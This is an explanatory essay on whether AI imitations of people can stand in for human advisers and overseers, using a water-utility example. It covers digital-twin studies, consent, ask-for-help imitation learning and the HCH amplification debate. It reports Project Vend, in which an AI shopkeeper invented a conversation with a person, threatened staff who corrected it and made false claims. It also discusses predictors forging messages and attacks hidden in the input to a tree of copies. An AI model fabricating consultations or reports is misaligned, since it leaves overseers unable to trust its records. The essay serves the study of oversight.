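In 2019, Cohen gave a rough figure of seven billion imitations, about one to watch each person on Earth, as surely enough to stop dangerous AI. Wei Dai asked whether imitations in charge of other imitations might become ambitious. Cohen thought the operators could stay in control, because they would decide what every imitation sees and could reward or punish it with almost no effort. He called this "a dictator's dream" and noted that rulers have held power over vast populations before. Wei Dai didn't think anyone had found a very robust way to do that, and worried about how so much power would affect the values of the real people at the top.

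### How well a particular person can be imitated

Researchers can now measure some of this with digital twins. In this field, a digital twin is a language model that has information about one real person and answers questions as that person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (originally titled *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*). An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

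The study included a second round because people don't always answer the same way twice. In the latest version, Claude Opus 5.5 plays the twins and never sees the survey answers it has to predict.

| What the prediction drew on | Survey answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
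| Their interview | 69.4% |
| Their interview and their other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details are barely more accurate than giving everyone the most popular answer. With the interview and survey together, Claude closes about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Readers may know the study for its figure of 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains is the twins' accuracy divided by that rate. On the newer numbers, the ratio is about 92%. But giving everyone the most popular answer scores 75% by the same calculation, so the ratio makes any method look good.

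The twins did worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins with the full record were off by 0.29 on average, twins with only demographic details by 0.27, and people repeating their own choices by 0.21. Guessing the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28. The twins tended more than the real people to choose whatever earned the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may capture the values people express but not how they act when something is at stake. A great deal is at stake in closing an intake, so the games are probably a better guide to Dana than the survey is.

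A stricter test used people who had already supplied even more data. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected answers to over 500 questions from more than 2,000 Americans. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They scored each twin on how close its answers came to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

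Random answers averaged 0.629 on this measure. A model given no information about the person scored 0.734, one given 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and the full twins scored 0.748. The twins were somewhat better at predicting which people would give higher answers than others, with an average correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues compare 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

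Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the much newer model behind Park and colleagues' latest results. They looked for some of the same faults and found that a twin with a full record now agrees with its own person more often (73%) than with a model that knows nothing about that person (64%). The questions also differ. People had stated about one in ten of their survey answers outright in the interview, and the interviews gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more. In Peng and colleagues' studies, people's earlier answers had less to do with the tasks they faced.

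An adviser's record may not need to be very long. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They had paid each person just $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. Choosing relevant evidence can help more than adding evidence. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that learns which of a person's past answers are relevant to which new questions. In one round of the Twin-2K-500 data, giving a small model only the relevant answers instead of the full record raised its exact matches from 57% to 62%.

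The utility's file on Dana is mostly text she wrote for other reasons, which makes imitating her harder. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models read people's social-media posts and fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. Reading the posts did not consistently help, and the models did worst on people with unusually high or low scores. The study used old models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so today's might do better.

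### Different names, similar answers

A network of different advisers is worth building only if the imitations differ in the ways the people do. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested this by reconstructing 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 people. The twins could reproduce average effects while showing little about which individuals differed from the average. Wang and colleagues point out that the averages would be the same even if the twins' answers were randomly assigned to the wrong people. Newer models and richer information helped on some measures, but not reliably.

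An imitation of Omar might therefore miss that he is unusually strict about infants, which could be why Dana called him. If the imitations of Ines and the others also drift toward the average expert, they will seldom disagree, even if there are many of them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give an example of how this could happen in a group. Simulated rural residents, coastal residents, urban planners and low-income renters discuss compulsory flood insurance. They all support the same subsidy plan, for reasons like "equity" and "resilience", and nobody mentions people losing their homes. Li and colleagues blame training that rewards safe, middle-of-the-road answers. Dana could easily mistake such agreement for several independent opinions.

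### Decisions that nobody has made before

All these scores come from questions that the person could answer, because researchers need the person's answer to score the twin's. *Identity from the Outside* notes that Park and colleagues tested recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks. They didn't test live conversation, have close acquaintances judge the twins, or follow people over a long period. Omar's advice would come in a live conversation, and Dana, who knows him, would notice if the imitation sounded wrong. The researchers in these studies also didn't ask whom a person would consult, which is the first thing an imitator of Dana has to get right.

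Researchers have also built networks of simulated people. The best-known is from *Generative Agents* (2023), which put 25 invented characters in a small virtual town, where they passed on news, got to know each other and organised a party. Seven of those invited didn't come, but the characters weren't modelled on real people, so there are no originals whose behaviour could be compared with theirs.

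A twin may also struggle when circumstances change. Li and colleagues say that benchmarks rarely test this, and that most models asked a "what if" question reword their earlier position instead of reconsidering it. Park and colleagues could judge their twins fairly because they knew how often people repeat their own answers. Better models won't make that possible for someone's first encounter with a strange contaminant, because it can't be repeated. If the imitation keeps the intake open and Dana would have closed it, we can't tell whether the imitation was wrong about her or she could have gone either way.

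A utility could get closer with a drill. It could invent a contaminant, let Dana phone the real Omar, who would phone the real Ines, and compare every call with what the network of imitations did. That would at least show whether the imitations ask the right people the right questions. But Dana might close the intake much more quickly in a drill, because no town would lose its water.

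## The view that only the real person will do

The simplest way to find out what Omar thinks is to phone him. People who hold this view can accept that imitations will improve. They argue that some of what Dana wants from her calls, above all her manager's permission, isn't information, so even a perfect prediction can't supply it. They can also point to mathematical guarantees that researchers have proved for systems that stop and ask a person when they are unsure.

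### Permission that nobody gave

Suppose the imitator predicts that the manager would let Dana close the intake, so it closes the intake, and a hospital has no water for six hours. The next morning the manager says she never agreed to this. She is right, because even a perfect prediction that she would agree is not her agreement.

Philosophers know this problem from arguments about the social contract. John Rawls proposed testing principles of justice by whether people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin (1973) replied in *The Original Position* that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagined two poker players who discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is winning and refuses. Perhaps the winner would have agreed before the game to throw in any hand dealt from a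 short deck, but he didn't, so the first player can argue only that such a rule is fair.

In Dworkin's other example, the owner of a painting would sell it for $100 on Monday, not knowing it is valuable, but learns its value on Tuesday. A court can't force the owner to sell for $100 on Wednesday just because the owner would have accepted that price on Monday. An imitation of Dana's manager raises the same difficulty, because it draws on what the manager approved in the past. If the hospital opened a dialysis ward last week, she may have a reason to refuse that isn't in her file.

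*Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch, 2017) describes consent as a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it. A yes that the manager would have given therefore doesn't count as consent. If the imitator acts on a predicted yes, its decision can be justified only by the reasons for closing the intake. The manager also hasn't accepted any responsibility for the decision, and Dana wanted to call her partly so that she would.

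Both philosophers discuss emergencies. Dworkin accepts that a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may ask whether he would consent to a transfusion. If he would, he has lost nothing by not being consulted. Enoch adds the case of a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge, whom you can't warn in time because you don't share a language. The imitator is in much the same position as the doctor if people are drinking the water and the manager's phone is off, but not if her phone is on.

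Enoch also defends hypothetical consent within limits, by separating two reasons for wanting a say. One is sovereignty, which means that the decision is yours to make. The other is nonalienation, which roughly means that what happens to you fits your deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. It therefore does little for the imitated manager, because her permission matters on account of the utility having given her the decision, and she probably has no deep commitments about intake valves. Her predicted answer could still be evidence that closing the intake is sensible, as an adviser's opinion would be, but the imitator would still lack permission.

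The manager could avoid this problem by signing a policy that lets the system act on her predicted approval for, say, any closure shorter than two hours. She would actually have consented to that rule, so Dworkin's objection wouldn't apply. But she can only delegate the kinds of decisions she has thought of, and she is unlikely to have thought of a contaminant nobody has seen before.

### What real people can do that imitations can't

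A similar argument has arisen over research. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to use language models in place of the people who take part in studies or help develop AI. Fourteen mentioned speed as a reason, and eight mentioned cost. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models might fix some problems, such as invented facts and a poor grasp of minority opinions. They think other problems would remain however good the models became, because real participants can withhold their data, opt out, object or resist, and replacing them with a model gives that control to the developers. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) likewise concludes that models can complement participants but can't replace them.

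Agnew and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who have little power over the developers, and a utility manager has plenty. Their argument fits Omar better. He can refuse to give an opinion until someone sends him the raw trace. A good imitation of him might refuse too, but the utility could reword the question and rerun it until it answered. The real Omar can also ring the health authority if he thinks the utility is covering something up. Agnew and colleagues add that some people may be glad to give up their part, and that asking them is the way to find out.

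### Acting only as far as the models agree

Apart from the question of permission, the imitator may be wrong about Dana. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that keeps several models of a person, acts to the extent that those models agree, and otherwise asks the person it is imitating. At two in the morning it would wake Dana, who could then phone Omar and her manager herself.

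1. The imitator starts with a large collection of models of Dana. Each one gives a probability for everything she might do next, and each has a starting weight. Whenever the real Dana makes a decision, the models that thought it likely gain weight and the others lose it.
2. The imitator ranks the models by weight and draws up a shortlist. A model makes the list if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model above it. The designers choose $\alpha$, which is a very small number. A smaller $\alpha$ gives a longer list.
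3. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model on the shortlist gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it hands the decision to Dana:

$$p_{\text{ask}} = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi'} \pi'(a)$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over the models on the shortlist and $a$ over the actions. Suppose the shortlist has just two models.

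| | Keep supplying | Close the intake | Warn the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading, model A | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Ordinary reading, model B | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Lowest of the two | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Tonight's reading, model A | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Tonight's reading, model B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Lowest of the two | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

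The imitator has a 70% chance of waking Dana tonight, up from 4% on an ordinary night. It may still act alone, but the chance that it will keep supplying water without waking her is only 10%, because model B predicts that Dana probably wouldn't keep supplying it.

The design also works if the imitator phones Omar itself. Phoning Omar can be one of its actions, and his reply is then an observation, like a sensor reading. An imitator doesn't have to predict its observations, so if the real Omar answers, it doesn't need a model of him or of Ines.

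### How strong the guarantees are

Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model of Dana stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is that model's starting weight. If $w$ is 1% and the designers set $\alpha$ at 0.01%, the probability is at least 99%.

While the correct model is on the list, the imitator is no more likely than Dana to take any given action on its own, because it always uses the lowest figure. It also passes some decisions to Dana, who might choose that action herself. Together, these make any action at most $1 + p_{\text{ask}}$ times as likely as it would be with Dana in charge. Over 100 decisions with a 1% chance of asking at each, the factor is at most $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. A disaster that Dana would cause in one such run in a million would happen in fewer than three in a million with the imitator.

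That calculation assumes that the imitator has already come to ask rarely. The proof that it will do so puts a limit on the sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities over all time:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t p_{\text{ask}}(t)^3\Big] \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. The limit is finite, so the questions must become rarer, though they may never stop altogether. With three actions and the values above, $s$ is about $7 \times 10^{15}$. An imitator that made one decision a second could ask about every one of them for more than 200 million years without breaking this limit.

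Cohen and colleagues also bound how likely bad events become. Suppose that some bad event would have probability $p$ if Dana made all of the first $t$ decisions. With the imitator in charge, the probability that it happens while the correct model is on the shortlist is at most

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27p} - 3\ln\ln\Big(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^3}$$

This bound goes to zero as $p$ does, so events that Dana would make sufficiently unlikely stay unlikely. But it shrinks slowly. Once $p$ is tiny, squaring it makes the bound only about eight times smaller. With $s$ in the quadrillions, the bound is above one, and therefore useless, for any probability a utility would estimate. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ a weakness and don't know whether a better proof exists. They suggest having the person make a run of decisions at the start, which would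 usually raise the weight of the correct model. Dana's file might have the same effect.

The toy example is more encouraging than the bounds. An employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for three fussy clients, one of whom might want a Michelin star every time and will leave if a recommendation lacks one. The imitator has about half a million models of the employee. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps involved a client's request, so it asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

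The assumption that the collection contains a correct model of Dana is harder to accept. Cohen and colleagues concede that a model of a real person will never match her exactly. If every model is wrong about Dana in the same way, the models will agree and the imitator will act without asking. That seems a real risk if the designers train all the models on one file that contains no emergencies.

The main results about events also assume that people respond to an action the same way whether Dana or the imitator chose it. Omar has known Dana for years and may be more guarded with a machine. Dana's manager might refuse a machine permission that she would give Dana.

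*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes another use for the asking imitator. Developers often train a goal-seeking AI with a penalty for straying from the behaviour of a trusted imitator. With an ordinary imitator, the penalty amounts to a rule against doing anything the imitator has learned the person would never do. An asking imitator gives low probability to anything that even one plausible model of the person rules out, so the rule becomes "Don't do anything I might never do". This is much safer in entirely new situations, because an ordinary imitator may not have learned what the person would refuse to do there.

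### Asking about unfamiliar situations

In another approach, the system uses no collection of models and asks for help whenever a situation looks too different from the ones it has already asked about. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that can ask a mentor what to do. Each decision has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the overall chance of avoiding it. The system never sees these chances and learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

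Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in the worst case, a system that asks about a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. They divide the possible situations into many small regions and make the right action in each region independent of the right action in the others. The system never asks about most of the regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess adds a small risk, and over enough decisions these risks make a catastrophe nearly certain.

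A positive result holds under two assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe in this one, with a possible loss that grows in proportion to the difference between the two situations. The second is that the mentor decides by a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. The system follows an ordinary learning algorithm that occasionally asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. Over time, both the share of decisions it asks about and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero.

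Local generalization could easily fail at the utility. Ines might know of two compounds, one harmless and one toxic, that produce almost the same readings on the monitor but require opposite actions.

A water utility needs a system that does more than avoid catastrophe, since never supplying water would also avoid poisoning anyone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also do their job well in a world where some mistakes are permanent. The paper compares the system with a mentor who starts from the same point and makes all the decisions, so a system that does permanent damage early on gets no credit for doing its best with what is left. Over time, the average gap between the system's performance and the mentor's goes to zero, as does the rate at which the system asks for help.

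The share of decisions that need a question falls slowly, though, at a rate that depends on $n$, the number of features that describe a situation. Over $T$ decisions, the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ in the first paper and $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ in the second. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, a million decisions would need the following numbers of questions.

| Features | First paper | Second paper |
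|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 530,000 |

A water utility surely has more than ten sensors. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are barely better than asking every time when $n$ is large, and that the method relies on something like a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. They expect that a stock of earlier examples, such as Dana's file, could greatly reduce the number of questions.

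*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers cases where a capable mentor may be too expensive or unavailable. It studies a system that has nobody to ask but can abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. Abstaining suits a trading program, which can decline to trade, but it doesn't suit the imitator on the night shift, because the water keeps flowing if the imitator does nothing.

Models may also disagree when nobody can wait for an answer. As a partial remedy, *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* suggests searching for questions that are likely to come up later and on which the predictors disagree, and asking a person about them early. The utility could run its models on invented readings during the day and ask Dana and Omar about the readings on which the models disagree.

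### The conversation with Sarah

All of this assumes that when the system asks, a person receives the question. That assumption failed in Project Vend, when the AI shopkeeper made up its conversation with Sarah. It did this even though its instructions gave it an email address for the real staff of Andon Labs and said that questions were free, although the firm charged by the hour for physical work.

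Corrections from real people didn't help at first. Anthropic reports that when an actual Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no Sarah, the model threatened to look for other restocking services. It then claimed that it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the Simpsons, to sign the contract in person. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

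The model's imaginary meeting with Anthropic's security team then ended the episode. The team had supposedly told it that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke, and it went back to running the shop. The meeting affected the model as a reassuring talk with a colleague might affect a person, but no one had checked anything and the explanation was false.

Parts of the setup misled the model, which was told, for example, that it was using email when its messages went through Slack. Still, the episode shows why an "Omar agrees" entry in the log shouldn't count as evidence that Omar agreed. The utility would do better to take the record of the call from the phone system, which the imitator can't write to, and to block any action that needs a reply until one arrives from outside the imitator.

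### Asking one time in a hundred thousand

An obvious objection is that people are slow. A system that makes thousands of decisions an hour can't wait for a manager to wake up, and if the people it consults rely on other systems that also consult people, the number of calls multiplies.

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposes that each time the system needs a person's feedback, it predicts what the person would say if asked, and acts on the prediction. With a small probability, say 0.001%, it also sends the person the question. The real answer can arrive long after the decision, because its purpose is to give the predictor something real to predict and learn from. The occasional question also keeps the person in practice.

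One manager could oversee a great many machines this way. She could also spend hours on each question, so the system would learn to predict her considered opinion and could give it within seconds. Christiano thought a very good predictor could be better than having her in the room, especially when the decision has to be made quickly or at an emotional moment. He proposed testing this by recording the circumstances of a decision and checking whether the AI or a person acting under pressure better predicts what someone would conclude after long thought.

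In a later exchange, Christiano made two claims about replacing a person's answers with predictions. The weaker claim was that this could cause a catastrophe only if a prediction was inaccurate, or if the system would have caused a catastrophe even with the real person answering. The stronger claim was that, if the person behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong.

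Yudkowsky (2015) accepted most of the weaker claim but pointed out that a person who has not seen the last 99 simulated questions may behave differently from one who has. Suppose the imitator wants to put off replacing a filter for a week, predicts that the manager would approve, and does this 99 times. The coin then comes up heads, and the manager sees one modest request and approves it. If she had received all hundred, she would have stopped the delays by the fifth. Every prediction may have been accurate for a manager who sees a single request, but the replacement has still been delayed by nearly two years.

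Christiano's scheme gives the person relevant context and plenty of time, so the manager could receive a list of the earlier delays. That would probably be enough in the case of the filter. It is less clear what to show her when a hundred unrelated decisions have slowly changed how the plant runs, because a person or a system has to work out which ones are relevant.

Against the stronger claim, Yudkowsky described ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. The person finds this mistake ridiculous, though it was a reasonable guess from what the AI had seen. Yudkowsky also imagined an important remark that a person has a 1% chance of making in each round. A predictor that always picks the most likely response will never make it. One that samples responses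 with the right probabilities would still go 100 rounds without making it about 37% of the time. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would realise by the hundredth round that the remark was overdue. But there may be no last round, and the decline may instead happen gradually over a million rounds.

The coin also handles rare events poorly. If one decision in 10,000 involves a strange reading, a coin that comes up heads once in 100,000 flips will send a person one of those readings per billion decisions, on average. *active learning for opaque predictors* treats mistakes in situations that people almost never check as the more fundamental problem with predicted feedback, and suggests asking about the most informative situations instead. An AI using the shortlist of Cohen and colleagues does something similar, because it asks when plausible models disagree. Neither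 the coin nor the shortlist would reliably catch the tenth barrel, because the coin would almost certainly come up tails and models trained only on red balls could all predict "red".

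## The view that no arrangement of imitated advisers is enough

Some critics would object to a tree of imitated people even if the imitations were good and everybody had agreed to them. They doubt that the tree can do the difficult thinking people want from it, or do it safely. Most of their arguments are about Christiano's amplification and distillation loop, which is meant to do much more than help one water utility through the night. But tonight's reading is also a problem nobody has solved before, so some of the objections apply to Dana's case too.

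Yudkowsky wrote up his objections in March 2018. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published them with Christiano's replies inserted between the paragraphs.

### Honest people who can't see what they are building

Yudkowsky starts with a point he expects Christiano to accept, that trustworthy parts don't guarantee a trustworthy whole. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows only English sits in a room with a huge set of instructions for handling Chinese symbols. Notes in Chinese come in, he follows the instructions, and sensible replies go out. Searle argued that the room doesn't understand Chinese, since the man doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks the room could understand it perfectly well even though the man doesn't, and that this is why a trustworthy man doesn't guarantee a trustworthy room. If somebody uses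 the room to order dinner, for example, the man's taste in food has no effect on the order.

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described what a large tree might look like in practice. People who each live for a single day would pass round one another's phone numbers, and nobody would have any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing but not unfair. If a copy of Dana is asked "Which of these two flow rates is higher?", she gives the same honest answer whether the people above her are working out how to clean a reservoir or how to poison one. Her decency can't affect the outcome, because nothing she sees gives her a reason to object.

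Yudkowsky's test case is a technique called Hessian-free optimisation. Training a neural network means adjusting many numbers to reduce its errors, which is a bit like walking downhill in fog. You can feel which way the ground slopes, but you could take better steps if you also knew how the slope changes as you move. The full table of those changes, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of numbers, so a network with a million numbers would need a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation gets much of the benefit of the table without ever writing it out.

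He asks how a relay of people who each work for one day could invent this technique if each starts the morning with arithmetic and has just about reached algebra by the evening. He admits the technique was already out of date, but he chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. While you can explain a second derivative as acceleration, he doubts that any metaphor would let someone without calculus design anything with this technique, or that such a person would think of the metaphor.

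The relay could manage it by blindly carrying out the steps of a computer program. But then the intelligence comes from the program rather than the people, whom Yudkowsky compares to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine. Letting the people break the rules when their consciences objected wouldn't help, since they can't tell whether a method they don't understand is serving good or evil. The complexity proofs about HCH have exactly this structure, so the tree in them gets its power in the way Yudkowsky fears.

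Christiano replied that he had never argued "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He thinks a system turns harmful for a specific reason, usually because some process inside it is searching for results people don't want. He hopes to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without creating one, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning people could still together carry out a harmful search, which would put him "back to square one".

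That is a better argument than the one Yudkowsky attacked, but it requires someone to notice when a harmful search has begun. Suppose thousands of copies of Dana draft explanations of the reading, and at each level the copy above forwards the draft she finds most convincing. Together, the copies are searching for persuasive explanations, even though each only wants a clear one.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a point about security. One way to protect the copies from manipulation is to let each one see only a small piece of the input. Langlois argued that any tree of copies good enough to answer general questions could probably also run whatever program someone had hidden in its input, even if no single piece could fool a copy. He compared this to a hacking technique in which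 the attacker adds no code but makes the computer jump between harmless fragments already there. William Saunders added that people who see less are also less likely to notice an attack.

### Whether a day is long enough

Christiano had offered the Go program AlphaGo as a model of amplification. AlphaGo explores possible moves, and a network learns to predict what the exploration will find. The improved network then makes the same amount of exploration more effective. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who won, so the system can always check whether it is improving. He imagined a different network that plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training a second network to reach the first one's conclusions without the extra time, and repeating this, would never get past that point, because there is no signal from outside the network that a move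 was bad.

Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them had only a short time.

Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with the idea of a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos, but he objected that the training method seemed to rule it out. The imitator needs a great many recorded examples, and nobody could collect enough of them if each one took a person a month. He also understood the early agents to be less clever than an average human, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day each would ever invent the wheel. cousin_it had much the same doubt about calculus and general relativity.

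Christiano thought experiments could settle part of this. He offered to run some, but first wanted Yudkowsky to say which tasks he would count as harder. His offer did not extend to inventing Hessian-free optimisation, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

### How exact the imitation has to be

Yudkowsky was enthusiastic about one part of the scheme, the imitation itself. You can easily test whether a program written by an AI solves Rubik's Cubes, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else. In his example, the program also makes the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem, because its work has only the properties that the person's own work would have. He said he would more or less trust Christiano with the keys to the universe, expecting him to hand them back later, and an exact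 imitation of Christiano would deserve the same trust.

Exact imitation is very hard. People are far cleverer than pocket calculators but still can't imitate one without pen and paper. Building a program that plays Go so much like the master Shusaku that a scholar couldn't tell the difference is harder than building one that beats him. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to imitate a person perfectly would have all of that person's abilities on top of its own, and would probably be cleverer than anyone alive. Anyone who planned to use perfect imitations to make powerful AI safe would therefore first need a powerful AI that nobody had yet made safe. Yudkowsky wouldn't even let that AI choose which questions to ask people during its training. An imitator that decides when to wake Dana chooses its questions, so he would presumably have doubts about that design too.

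Whether a less exact imitation can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would still trust a copy of Christiano that was exactly like him except for an IQ five points lower. An imitation that is only good enough to fool a human judge could be doing anything the judge would miss. Yudkowsky didn't claim to know how quickly trust should fall between those extremes, and he thought Christiano's plan depended on the answer.

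Christiano himself had reached a similar conclusion. His essay *Against mimicry* describes a person who tries to stack some blocks in three seconds. The person succeeds 95% of the time, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. If the designers ask for the behaviour that most often matches the person's, the robot should fail every time, because failing matches the person in 5% of trials and a slow success never does. Similarly, an imitator that can't follow Dana's reasoning on her good nights might imitate her best by repeating her mistakes. Christiano concluded that an imperfect copy comes with no guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do", and that people wouldn't want that guarantee anyway, since the most useful thing the robot can do is stack the blocks slowly,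 which the person never does.

So Christiano accepted this half of the dilemma and told Yudkowsky that he wasn't relying on perfect imitation, which he thought implausible. He had two other safeguards in mind. One is informed oversight, in which a more capable system checks a weaker one, with enough access to its internal workings to tell whether an action has a harmful purpose. The other is to look for situations in which the system would behave badly, or to prove that there are none. With both in place, imitations could make plenty of mistakes without doing anything dangerous. Christiano called both problems hard, and said he would largely give up on his approach if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible.

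This reply changes the purpose of imitation. If an imitation of Omar is slightly inaccurate, its resemblance to him no longer gives the utility much reason to trust it, so that reason has to come from the checks.

Christiano had also once suggested training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one was honestly trying to predict, and sending a question to a real person whenever they disagreed. Yudkowsky tried to work out the cost. Suppose a dishonest predictor picks a billion of the messages in a huge tree and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of being a forgery. About a thousand forgeries will get through. But each comparison with a real person's message counts against that predictor by only one part in a million, so after a million comparisons its odds of being honest have fallen by a factor of

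$$\left(\frac{999{,}999}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

Bringing the odds down a thousandfold takes about seven million comparisons. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million, because some of a million dishonest predictors would get lucky. Each comparison uses a day of somebody's thinking, so 14 million would take one person about 38,000 years. Christiano guessed that clever mathematics could cut the number of comparisons to a handful for each bad predictor. But by then he had become pessimistic about the whole idea for other reasons, and said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be too much.

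Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme would work only for someone who already had a safe superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, and admitted that no MIRI paper had solved the problem either. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real but thought most of them would affect any other approach too.

### Why well-meaning organisations still fail

In 2022 another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, argued against these schemes from ordinary experience of work. He called his argument a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions, so it is harsher than his considered opinion. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. Its defenders say it would have no office politics because the copies all want to help. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies fail even though most bureaucrats want to help too.

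Wentworth's explanation is that people are bad at finding ways to divide up intellectual work. A good division lets everyone do their part without constantly consulting the others. Production lines and competitive markets show that good divisions exist, but not that people can find one for any problem. The people in a consultation tree have to find one for question after question, and he thinks a single important question that nobody can divide would spoil the result.

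Wentworth gives the example of a business owner who knows what the business needs and asks a lawyer, who knows the law, to draw up a contract. He expects the contract to be worse than one written by an owner who also knows the law, even though people have had centuries to improve this arrangement and plenty of money to gain from doing so. An engineer who had worked on laser systems described the same difficulty in technical teams. Ten people could design something better than any one of them could alone, but only because they explained things to each other until their knowledge largely overlapped. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to use a different algorithm, or to discover that the customer needed something else. The project would have failed if the ten people had been replaced with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time.

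One entrant in Christiano's prize thread raised a related worry about creative insight. People sometimes think about a problem for years before the answer suddenly comes to them. They don't know how they reached it, so they can't assign the steps to copies of themselves. Christiano's own list of possible fatal problems included thinking that is too big to learn safely from a person but can't be safely divided. If Dana's best decision tonight would come from a hunch based on twenty years of watching the river, she may have no smaller questions to ask.

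Wei Dai, who is himself sceptical of HCH, thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists' explanations of why firms waste effort nearly always assume that people have different interests, and copies of one person would mostly share theirs. Real organisations also have to limit how many people they use because labour is expensive, whereas HCH can add any number of coordinators for free. He asked why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

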